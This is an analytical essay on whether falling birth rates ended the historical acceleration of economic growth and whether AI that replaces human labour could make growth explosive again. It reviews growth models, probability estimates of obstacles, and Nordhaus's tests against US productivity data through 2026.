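The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people work in research. Davidson reports a 2014 estimate by John Fernald and Jones that this rising share accounted for 58% of growth since 1950 and better education for another 20%. Without them, growth of 2% would have been about 0.4%. Neither source of growth can continue forever, since the share of people in research can't exceed 100% and time in school is limited by lifespan.

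In the long run, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. The latest UN projection has world population rising from 8.3 billion in 2026 to a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, an average of 0.37% a year.

| Growth in researchers (% a year) | Long-run growth in income per person (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.37 (UN projection to 2084) | 0.2 |
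| 0 | 0 |

Growth would take decades to fall that far. Under the same assumptions, if income is growing by 2% a year and the number of researchers stops rising today, income growth would drop to 1% after about 27 years and to 0.5% after about 80. Poorer countries could delay the slowdown by training many more researchers, even if world population hardly grew.

A shrinking population would eventually stop growth. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, all future research would add up to only a hundred years of today's effort. Technology would level off at about 1.65 times its present level, and income per person at roughly 2.3 times. Jones discussed population decline in a 2020 paper, *The End of Economic Growth?*, and Davidson cites him as accepting that slower population growth means slower income growth. Davidson also cites a 2017 projection by the economist Kruse-Andersen, in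 which income per person grows by an average of only 0.45% a year until 2100, even if population growth doesn't slow.

### Do the dates fit?

If falling birth rates ended the acceleration, growth should have stopped accelerating first in the countries where birth rates fell first. At first sight, the dates fit this prediction well.

| | Demographic change | End of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
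| Richest economies | Birth rates fall from about 1880 | Frontier growth roughly constant from about 1900 |
| World | Population growth peaks in 1968 | GWP low relative to Roodman's model from 1960 |

The date when frontier growth stopped accelerating is approximate. Davidson judged from graphs for the United States, England and France that growth clearly accelerates in data starting in 1700, still accelerates in data starting in 1800, and looks constant in data starting in about 1900. Roodman's model, fitted to French income per person, overestimated every observation after 1870.

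For the world as a whole, the match in timing is weak evidence that falling birth rates slowed the flow of new ideas. Slower population growth lowers GWP growth immediately, even if research continues as before. Any effect on ideas would come much later, because a child born in 1968 would not have started a research career until about 1990. In rich countries, too, people born after birth rates began to fall in 1880 were barely adults by 1900, and their discoveries would have taken still longer to affect incomes.

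The US record also fits the theory poorly. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person averaged 1.7% a year from 1820. If researchers had been a constant share of the population, income growth should eventually have fallen fourfold too.

Davidson replies that other changes made up the difference. A larger share of people went into research, more countries reached the frontier, education improved, and women and people of colour gained access to jobs that had been closed to them. Research also takes time to raise productivity, and frontier growth seems to have slowed since about 2000. He concludes that the record is only weak evidence against semi-endogenous models.

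This is a reasonable defence, but it makes steady growth harder to explain. Several unrelated changes would have had to offset falling population growth at roughly the right pace for more than a century. Davidson rejects most other growth models because they require a similar coincidence.

### The trouble with steady growth

Many models produce constant growth only if one number takes an exact value, which economists call a knife-edge condition. In a well-known group of models from the early 1990s, including one by Paul Romer, φ must equal one. With a fixed number of researchers, growth fades to zero if φ is any lower, and output goes to infinity if φ is any higher.

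Two separate forces determine φ. Researchers use up the easy discoveries, which lowers it, and they use existing knowledge to make new discoveries, which raises it. Davidson sees no reason for these to balance exactly. He compares expecting them to balance to expecting an even match between a tennis player with a broken arm and one with a broken leg.

Models that rely on investment instead of research have the same problem. In Marvin Frankel's 1962 model, doubling the capital per worker must exactly double each worker's productivity. Robert Solow said that anyone counting on such a coincidence "would have to believe in the tooth fairy". In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, people who know twice as much must learn exactly twice as fast. Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models needs some such condition.

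Growth can stay roughly steady over 150 years without φ being exactly one. With a fixed number of researchers and initial growth of 2%, a φ of 0.9 would lower growth only to 1.5% over that time, and a φ of 1.1 would raise it to 2.9%. The more serious problem is that the number of researchers has risen enormously, which should have made growth much faster if φ were near one.

Semi-endogenous models avoid both problems because they work with any φ below one. They require the number of researchers to grow at a steady rate, which is roughly what happened in the twentieth century. Pietro Peretto proposed a different solution in a 2020 model, in which new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly, just fast enough to prevent an explosion. Davidson finds two of the model's implications implausible. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, although many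 industries have become more concentrated, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that semi-endogenous models explain the recent period of steady growth. He reached this figure by judgement, mostly by ruling out the alternatives, and says good evidence for choosing between growth theories is very hard to find. He also gives about a 25% chance that frontier growth will continue at around 2% until 2100 even if population growth slows, because economists may have missed whatever keeps it steady.

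A semi-endogenous model can describe the twentieth century correctly whatever caused the earlier acceleration, so his 75% is not the probability that falling birth rates ended it. The difficulty of explaining steady growth makes both a slowdown and a return to acceleration more believable.

### A finished jump, or bad luck

If growth accelerated in a few separate jumps, it may have stopped accelerating around 1900 because the industrial jump was complete. Falling birth rates could then be another result of industrialization, which made schooling more valuable, rather than the reason the acceleration ended. The dates can't distinguish this account from Davidson's, because growth levels off after industrialization in both. But Davidson's demographic account predicts that income growth will slow as the number of researchers grows more slowly, whereas a completed jump is compatible with 2% growth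 continuing.

Davidson gives some weight to jumps and accepts that the Industrial Revolution involved important changes that his preferred theory leaves out. He still thinks more people producing more ideas played a large part in the acceleration. His main evidence is Kremer's comparison of five isolated regions, which supports a link between population and invention but does little to explain why growth stopped accelerating.

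Bad luck is a less convincing explanation. By Davidson's count, the world economy grew 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020 without accelerating, compared with 1.7-fold during the slow period from 200 BCE to 1000 CE. Total output in frontier economies has grown ten- to fifteenfold since about 1900. The current slow period has therefore spanned far more growth than earlier ones did, which suggests a lasting cause.

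### Did ideas get harder to find instead?

Roodman's fit to twelve thousand years of GWP gave a φ of 0.20, while modern US data give about −3. Perhaps the acceleration ended because research became much less productive, and falling birth rates had little to do with it.

Davidson tests this by changing one thing at a time. In Jones's and Kremer's models, lowering φ from 0.5 to −2 does not end the acceleration as long as output still leads to more people and land is not too important. Breaking the link between output and population ends it at either value of φ. He concludes that the demographic transition was the crucial change.

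But this test covers only whether growth accelerates, and how quickly it accelerates matters too. A φ of −3 corresponds to a scale exponent of about 0.15 in Roodman's formula, instead of 0.55. With the lower exponent, the 5.4-fold rise in output since 1970 would have increased the growth rate by only about 30%, for example from 4% to 5.2%, rather than to 10% with the higher exponent. Harder research could therefore account for most of the missing acceleration, but not all of it, because the formula still predicts some acceleration and world growth fell.

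### Could skills take the place of children?

The strongest reply to the demographic explanation comes from Roodman's model with several inputs. Parents who have fewer children and educate them better are still investing in future workers, and better-educated workers may produce more ideas. Roodman includes this choice in his simulated economy of technology, capital, population and skills. Each time technology doubles, a given amount of output adds about 7% fewer people and about 7% more skills. Population and skills have the same exponent, 0.3, so the two effects cancel out, and output still explodes for any φ above −9.

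This is a fair objection to any account based only on the number of people. However, the model includes a much milder demographic transition than the real one. In the model, output still adds people, though somewhat fewer per dollar, so population eventually explodes along with everything else. In reality, population growth slowed while output rose. Roodman also chose the 7% effects for illustration rather than estimating them. And the model lets skills grow without limit, although human minds and lifespans are finite, as Davidson says of a similar model.

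A better test is to stop population from responding to output but let skills respond. Under the general stability condition in Roodman's paper, and with his exponents, growth then accelerates if φ is above about −1.6. If skills do not respond either, the threshold in Davidson's simplified version is −0.67.

| Estimate of φ | Data | People, skills and capital respond to output | Only skills and capital respond | Only capital responds |
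|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | GWP since 10,000 BCE | Accelerates | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| −1.3 | GWP since 1000 CE | Accelerates | Accelerates | Steady |
| −3 | United States, 1930–2015 | Accelerates | Steady | Steady |

"Steady" here assumes that population keeps growing at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to output. If population growth slows, so does income growth.

The first row is a problem for the demographic explanation. If Roodman's long-run estimate of φ still applied, growth would have kept accelerating after birth rates fell. Davidson acknowledges this and gives three reasons to think the estimate is too high for the modern economy: growth has not accelerated for 120 years, the same method gives a φ of −1.3 when the data start in 1000 CE, and the long-run estimate may include one-off gains such as better institutions for research.

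The first of these reasons is partly circular, because the evidence that ideas are hard to find is the missing acceleration itself, which falling birth rates are supposed to explain. Bloom's research data are better evidence because they measure research effort directly. They support the last row, in which the broken link between output and population ends the acceleration even if skills keep growing with output. But the explanation then requires a change in φ as well as the fall in birth rates, because in this model the fall alone would not have ended the acceleration at the φ estimated from the full record.

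Jones's model needs only one, because its research depends on people and can't just use more output. Even at a φ of 0.5, growth stops accelerating once extra output no longer leads to more people. Real research uses both equipment and researchers, and researchers' wages rise with everyone else's, so a richer country with the same population can't hire many more of them just by spending more. This favours Jones's version for an economy that depends on human researchers, and Davidson expects such an economy to grow more slowly this century unless AI can take over their work.

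## Would AI that replaces workers restart the acceleration?

According to the demographic account, growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to extra workers. The AI-labour adjustment is based on the idea that extra output could be spent on machines that do the work instead.

Davidson illustrates it with a deliberately extreme story in which Google announces robots that can do anything a human worker can do, for less money. Total labour is then human labour plus robot labour, so labour can accumulate again because people can build more robots. More ideas lead to more output, more output pays for more robots, and the robots come up with more ideas.

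He also describes the change in terms of capital. Investment in laptops can't sustain growth by itself, because extra laptops stop being useful once everyone who can use one has one. Investment in AI systems that replace both the laptop and its user doesn't have this limit.

History supports this argument by analogy, since growth accelerated the last time labour could be accumulated. But economists can reach the same conclusion from models of the modern economy, without ancient data.

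### Growth with full automation

Suppose machines can do every task, in research as well as in production. Output then depends only on technology (A) and capital (K), which now includes AI systems and robots:

output = A × K

Doubling the number of machines doubles output, because the machines need nobody to operate them. If people invest a fixed share s of output in new machines, and machines don't wear out, then

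capital growth = s × A

Machines also replace the researchers:

technology growth = K^λ × A^(φ−1)

Here λ measures how much research speeds up when more machines do it. If λ is one, twice as many machines find ideas twice as fast, and if it is below one, they partly duplicate each other's work. As before, a φ below one means ideas get harder to find.

The two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio. If technology lags, the growing stock of machines speeds up research, and if technology gets ahead, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. Once the ratio is fixed, A must rise in proportion to K^λ × A^(φ−1). Rearranging, and writing ∝ for "is proportional to", gives

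A ∝ K^(λ / (2 − φ))

Output is A × K, so it is proportional to K^((2 − φ + λ) / (2 − φ)). The growth rate is proportional to A. Combining the two,

growth rate ∝ output^(λ / (2 − φ + λ))

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with a scale exponent of λ / (2 − φ + λ). If λ is 1 and φ is −2.1, the value from US research data, the exponent is 1 / 5.1, or about 0.2.

New ideas getting harder to find slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it. Even if technology stood still, machines would keep producing more machines at a constant rate, so research effort would keep growing exponentially. With φ at −2.1, each doubling of technology takes almost nine times as much research as the last, but the stock of machines eventually grows large enough to supply it. Better technology then makes that stock grow faster, whereas it did not make the number of human researchers grow faster after birth rates fell.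 Technology grows only about a quarter as fast as capital, but as it improves, the growth rate of the whole economy rises.

Some inputs, such as land, may stay fixed. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that growth still accelerates as long as fixed inputs account for less than about 32% of production. If they account for 10%, the scale exponent is about 0.14. The paper calls this argument from increasing returns moderately strong evidence for explosive growth.

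All of this follows from the first equation, output = A × K, which assumes that machines can do everything but is not evidence that they ever will.

### What an AI worker costs

A scale exponent of 0.2 is too low to produce explosive growth soon if growth starts from today's rate. An economy growing at 3% a year would take 153 years to reach 30%, and its output would rise about 126,000-fold in that time. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, it would take 55 years. If growth jumped to 10% when machines replaced workers, reaching 30% would take another 34 years at the 0.2 exponent, or eight or nine years if growth jumped to 20%.

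Whether growth becomes explosive this century therefore depends mostly on how much it jumps at the start. The historical record can't show the size of that jump, which depends on the price of AI workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this jump with a model that has no technological progress at all. Labour has an exponent of 0.7 and other capital 0.3, and people can invest in either, because AI systems count as labour. Using US figures for output, employment and capital, they arrive at

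growth rate ≈ 1,262 × saving rate / (cost of an AI worker in dollars)^0.7

The cost calculation starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At the hardware prices it uses, computing on that scale costs about $15,000 per worker.

| Cost of an AI worker | Annual growth if people save 20% of output |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $1,500 | 150% |

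The first row corresponds to a higher estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^16 operations per second, so uncertainty about that speed is enough to make the difference between brisk and explosive growth. By their figures, hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years, which would move the economy down one row of the table in about eight years.

The formula leaves out several costs. Chips wear out or become obsolete, and if they lose 30% of their value a year, people would have to save about 40% of output instead of 20% to reach 30% growth. AI workers would also need robot bodies for many jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000, and adding that to the cost of every AI worker would reduce growth from 30% to about 7%. They expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them. The calculation also assumes that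 AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge another weakness in the argument. When a population doubles, output can double because twice as many people want the same goods. AI workers would have to make the existing people richer, which might be harder without new products. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the gap between average and very rich people is already huge, so output could rise a great deal before new products were needed.

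### When some tasks stay human

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled partial automation in a 2017 paper. Davidson illustrates their central idea with the example of making cheese sandwiches. If machines make the bread and cheese almost instantly, but a person still assembles the sandwiches, the number of sandwiches depends on how fast that person works. Growth in the whole economy likewise ends up depending on "what is essential but hard to improve".

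How much a bottleneck limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, more of the other tasks can't make up for a shortage of one. Between zero and one, they can make up for it only up to a limit. Above one, enough of the other tasks can replace it completely.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, machines do 90% of tasks and people do the remaining 10%. If both kinds of work start at 1, output is

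output = 1 / (0.9 / machine work + 0.1 / human work)

| Machine work | Output | Share of income paid for human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100% |

Output can rise at most tenfold, even with unlimited machine work. A tenfold rise is equal to about nine years of growth at 30%.

In practice, growth would slow sooner. If machine work grew by 50% a year, output would grow by 43% in the first year and by more than 30% a year for four years, but growth would fall to 7% by the tenth year. People would then be paying mostly for tasks that machines can't do, so further progress in the other tasks would add little to growth.

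The tenfold limit assumes that the number of people doing the human tasks stays the same. If all the displaced workers moved into those tasks, there would be ten times as much human work, and output could rise 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu use this more favourable assumption in their third argument, that automation could cause explosive growth for a while even if it never raised the long-run growth rate. With a share f of tasks left to people and an elasticity of σ, their formulas for the largest possible increase are

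workers stay put: (1/f)^(σ / (1 − σ))

workers move: (1/f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

| Tasks left to people | Elasticity | Largest increase if workers stay put | Largest increase if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 10% | 0.7 | 215-fold | 2,150-fold |
| 5% | 0.7 | 1,100-fold | 22,000-fold |

The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured: the elasticity of substitution between automated tasks and the last human ones, and the share of tasks left to people. Erdil and Besiroglu base the elasticity on studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy, which give a range of 0.45 to 0.87. People still do most tasks in the economy those studies describe, so the elasticity for the last human tasks could be quite different. The share left to people is a guess. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker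 than their other two.

### Why past automation did not speed up growth

The 2017 paper also offers an explanation for why a century of automation did not raise the growth rate. Growth can stay steady if machines take over the same fraction of the tasks people still do each year. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes output grow by about 2% a year indefinitely.

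Growth accelerates if the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year rises. Davidson gives the example of machines taking over half of the remaining tasks in one year, two-thirds the next and three-quarters the year after. Growth could then keep accelerating without machines ever doing every task, provided the machines also keep improving. He finds a rising fraction about as plausible as a constant one, though neither he nor the 2017 paper gives evidence about which to expect from AI.

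It also matters which tasks machines take over. In another version of the model, machines do all the research but producing goods still requires human labour. Growth then accelerates if φ is above zero and slows if φ is below zero. With φ at −2.1, fully automating research would not restart the acceleration, because output would eventually rise by a roughly constant amount each year and percentage growth would fall toward zero.

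Davidson's preferred reply is that working out how to automate tasks is itself research, so AI that could do all research would probably automate production too. He adds that ideas may be easier to find in the fields that matter most for building AI. Bloom and his colleagues estimated a φ of 0.8 for computer hardware, and a 2020 study estimated 0.85 for machine-learning software. These estimates make rapid AI progress more plausible, but they don't show that AI could take over jobs that are hard to automate for other reasons, such as a lack of capable robots.

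### Benjamin Jones's objections

Benjamin Jones also reviewed Davidson's report. He gave no probability but thought 30% growth by 2100 was very unlikely, and much less likely than Davidson did.

He disputed the use of tenfold jumps as a precedent. Past growth rose by about three percentage points from near zero, so the ratio depends on the choice of starting rate. A rise to 3% is tenfold from 0.3%, a hundredfold from 0.03% and infinite from zero. On his reading, history shows that growth can rise by three percentage points, but nobody has seen the 27-point rise that a tenfold jump from 3% would require.

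Davidson conceded that this weakened his argument, but pointed out that the same reasoning in 1600 would have ruled out 3% growth. He also suggested using only ancient growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, to avoid arbitrarily small starting rates.

Jones then calculated that 30% annual growth would raise income about a thousandfold in roughly 25 years. Average income in the United States is now about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so the economy would have to repeat all the gains in human history ten times over. Davidson answered that income understates early progress, because most of it supported a larger population instead of making each person richer. He preferred to say that ten years of 30% growth would produce about as much progress as the past century did.

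They disagreed mainly about bottlenecks. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Farming once made up about half of US output and now makes up a couple of percent, because food became cheap as farms became more productive. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, yet US productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Jones expects AI to follow the same pattern. For example, self-driving cars would replace drivers, but passengers would not arrive any sooner, and more cars might make traffic worse.

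Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise, using an elasticity of two-thirds. If workers stay at their current tasks, Jones's figure implies an elasticity of about 0.37. Both elasticities are possible, so this part of the disagreement is about a number that neither of them could measure.

Davidson also argued that large gains might not need new infrastructure. If everyone in the world could consume as much as someone who spends $1 million a year, average income would rise about 100-fold, which over 18 years is growth of roughly 30% a year. Jones replied that many countries do not even use existing technology, because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no account of how AI would solve those problems. Davidson thought AI could at least make up for a shortage of skilled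 workers, which explains part of the income gap between countries.

By the end, Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it. A century at that rate would make people 250 billion times richer. Davidson agreed that such growth was less likely the longer it had to last. This narrows the disagreement considerably, since a short burst would still count as explosive growth.

### How likely is each obstacle to block explosive growth?

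Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and gave each a range for the probability that it would block explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance of blocking | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The incentives to use it are enormous, and it keeps getting cheaper |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | Output could rise about 100-fold first |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | The last tasks to be automated add the most |
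| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to deploy widely | 10–33% | Many tasks would have to stay human |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past errors in measuring output were small |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Cheap AI workers could raise growth without it |
| People prefer human work | 1–10% | The preference would have to cover too many tasks |
| Earlier technologies did not raise growth | 1–10% | None of them made labour accumulable |
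| The laws of physics limit output | 1–10% | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

**Physical inputs.** Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could rise at least 100-fold even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently. That leaves room for about 17 years of growth at 30% a year, but it doesn't show that people could build power stations and mines that quickly. On speed, Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. Growth of 30% would be twice that peak, although AI could help with the construction.

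They also tried an outside view. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped responding to output. A simple rule for rare events gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. They lowered this figure because they found the specific bottlenecks unconvincing, so the range in the table is partly a judgement.

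Jones pointed out that an AI system might need a larger particle collider to decide between its theories, and would have to wait for someone to build it. Davidson's reply covers bottlenecks in general. He expects huge incentives to remove them, notes that some businesses already grow by 30% a year, and says AI workers could run much faster than people. That speed wouldn't shorten an experiment that has to run for five years, however. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than 50%, but admits he has spent little time on the question.

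The model of full automation gives a better answer. If research can't be hurried, extra machines contribute less to it, which means a lower λ. With a λ of 0.5, the US research data imply a φ of about −0.55, and the scale exponent falls only from 0.20 to 0.16. Slow experiments would therefore weaken the acceleration but not end it, unless research reached a point where extra machines made no difference. Slow experiments would also have little effect on the initial jump in growth, which comes from cheap AI workers and doesn't require new ideas.

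**Regulation.** Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or limit the data that developers may use. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be large and training a given system takes less and less computing. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, but smugglers took both abroad.

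The English example is not a close parallel, since England wanted to keep the machines for itself and never tried to stop its own factories from using them. Davidson argues that a single country without restrictions would be enough. But if that country produced 1% of world output and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would take about 20 years to reach half of world output. Other governments would have plenty of time to copy it or interfere.

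**Demand for human work.** People may always want human carers, athletes and priests. Computers play better chess than any person, but people still pay to watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences cover 5% to 10% of tasks and use an elasticity of 0.7, which leaves room for output to rise by a factor of thousands. Even with 25% of tasks and an elasticity of one-third, they get an eightfold rise, enough for about eight years of 30% growth. However, that figure assumes displaced workers all move into the protected jobs. If they don't, output only doubles, enough for less than three years at that rate.

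Davidson adds that some groups may not share the preference, and their economies could grow explosively while others kept growing slowly. He also doubts that countries would spend almost everything on human services and give up the military and economic power that automated industries could provide.

**Slow automation.** A 10,000-fold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years would require growth of 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at the very most, and over 35 years the same increase would require 30% a year. They also expect most of the growth to come late. If machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, with an elasticity of 0.5 and workers moving to the remaining tasks, growth starts at 2% and is still only 4% when humans do half the tasks. It passes 30% when the human share falls from 8% to 7%. If automation stalls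 while humans still do 10% of tasks, growth never reaches 30%.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all tasks, which on their scale means 33% to 66%. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. Naively combining their probability ranges for the nine objections gives a lower figure. If the objections were independent and each had the midpoint of its range as its probability, there would be about a 24% chance that none of them would block explosive growth.

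They reply that the objections are correlated. If very capable AI is good at getting around obstacles, it will probably get around most of them, and if it isn't, several objections will hold at once. This is reasonable, but nobody has estimated how strong the correlation is, so the overall probability is as much a matter of judgement as the individual probabilities are.

### Simulating the transition

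Newer work simulates the years before full automation instead of assuming it has already happened. One example is the model in *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In the model, investment pays for computing power and for research into better chips and software. More computing power allows AI to do more tasks and supplies more "digital workers" to do them. These workers raise output, part of which pays for more computing power.

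The model predicts growth of about 6% to 60% a year while automation is under way, or 2 to 20 times the recent 3%. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70%. They were surprised to see this so long before full automation, because the model includes bottlenecks between tasks (its default elasticity is about 0.6).

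The formula for workers who move implies that automating 30% of tasks at that elasticity raises output at most about 2.5-fold. Growth can therefore exceed 20% at that stage only because the model automates tasks quickly, and growth can't stay that high unless automation continues.

Potlogea and Ho then added three kinds of friction: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. With all three included, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

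With its default settings, the model gives growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The recent average is about 3% a year. The model also puts the optimal level of AI spending in 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. This is what an all-knowing planner would spend if full automation were certain to pay off. Real spending is far lower, which may mean that investors are too cautious or that the model leaves out something they can see. Potlogea and Ho lean somewhat towards the first explanation but can't identify the main cause.

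*GATE* (2025) lists many simplifications, which don't all push growth in the same direction. Leaving out technological progress outside AI probably makes the model's growth too slow. The modelers omitted it partly because including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, and the model's planner can't make sensible choices when future consumption is infinite. *GATE* therefore doesn't test the old feedback loop between general technology and output. Its fast growth comes from a rising number of digital workers and better AI hardware and software.

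Other simplifications probably make the model's growth too fast. The model assumes that AI systems can replace people in physical jobs without robots, and that developers never run out of training data. It also combines better hardware and better software into a single measure of "effective" computing power. Extra chips can't speed up the steps in real AI research that have to happen one after another. The paper cites a 2024 estimate by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. According to Potlogea and Ho, some AI researchers make the opposite criticism and think AI could improve its own software very rapidly without more hardware.

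The most important assumption is that every task becomes automatable once there is enough computing power. The modelers chose how much computing power full automation requires, and *GATE* describes this amount as highly uncertain. If they left a tenth of tasks to people permanently, output would eventually hit a ceiling, as in the example with the elasticity of 0.5, and any explosive growth would be temporary.

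## Do economic data show AI replacing labour in this way?

If machines were replacing workers, official statistics should show it before growth became explosive. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed six tests for this change and applied them to the United States. He defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, somewhat below the 30% that counts as explosive here, and tentatively concluded that one was not near.

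His tests come from a model with two inputs, labour and information capital, such as computers and software. An earlier version of the paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015), simulates it with capital that becomes 10% more efficient each year and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, so that capital can replace labour fairly easily. Capital's share of income creeps up for decades, and growth runs off the top of his chart after about 70 years. Once capital earns nearly all the income,

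growth rate = h + s × output per unit of capital

Here h is the yearly gain in capital's efficiency and s is the saving rate. Output per unit of capital also rises at rate h, so if h is 10%, the second term doubles about every seven years. Growth is therefore superexponential but not hyperbolic, and output stays finite at every date. A blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation is constant.

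### The tests and their results

The table lists the six tests from the 2021 article, followed by two that appear only in the 2015 version.

| Test | Expected if capital takes over | Nordhaus's result | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above one | Ambiguous, close to one | No regular estimates |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative | Equal to the average since 1947 |
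| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Positive, but 80% only in about 2100 | 47%, the highest since 1947 |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Negative | Experts disagree about what to expect |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Positive, but more than a century away | Still rising |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss gains within it | Negative | No regular estimates |
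| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falling ever faster | Negative | No regular estimates |
| Real wages | Rising ever faster | Negative | Up 1.0% in a year |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%, so he chose 80% as the level to watch. Capital's share has risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and by extending that trend he projected that it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years.

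Much of the evidence was already old when the article came out. The spreadsheet of capital stocks in the replication files, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), dates from June 2014. Nordhaus's results therefore describe the economy before large language models.

Economic data show that cheaper computing had not been enough to raise growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, but the price of all private capital relative to wages fell by only 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012. Most capital is still buildings and ordinary machinery. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* tests a similar idea from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose theory of accelerating technology implied US growth of at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. Through 2024, growth exceeded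 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics failed to capture much of what Silicon Valley was producing. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. If that technology made an airline more efficient, the gain would appear in the airline's output even if statisticians had mismeasured the computers. Consumers bought the rest, worth about 2.5% of GDP. If official figures understated productivity growth in those products by as much as 10 points a year, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.25 points. Nordhaus's 2015 paper gives 0.025, apparently an arithmetic slip. The corrected figure is still far too small to hide explosive growth, though it is large compared with ordinary changes in productivity growth.

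### Productivity growth is back to average

The latest official figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November. They cover US businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
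| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity growth has recovered from the weak years after the financial crisis. Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the 1.5% rate of those years. AI may account for some of this, but the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, and growth has only returned to its long-run average. Productivity growth has also slowed since 2024, even as AI systems improved quickly.

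Output shows even less sign of acceleration. It rose by 2.3% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, below the average of 2.7% a year since the end of 2019. Productivity growth held up partly because hours worked rose by only 0.2%. Companies that used AI to produce the same amount with fewer workers would also raise output per hour, at least until the displaced workers found other jobs. The feedback loop also requires total output to grow faster, because the extra output has to pay for more machines.

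World growth doesn't show an acceleration either, with the IMF forecasting 3.1% for 2026, well below the fitted hyperbolic curve.

Quarterly figures are too erratic to settle the question. The bureau's first estimates of annualized productivity growth were 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025 and 0.3% for the first quarter of 2026. Its latest figure, for the third quarter of 2026, is 3.6%. It also raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%. GDP estimates are revised too. According to Quartz (2026), the government cut its figure for annualized GDP growth in the first quarter from 2.0% to 1.6%.

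### Why capital's share is rising

Labour's share of income has fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47% counts as capital's share, although it includes other income, such as part of what the self-employed earn.

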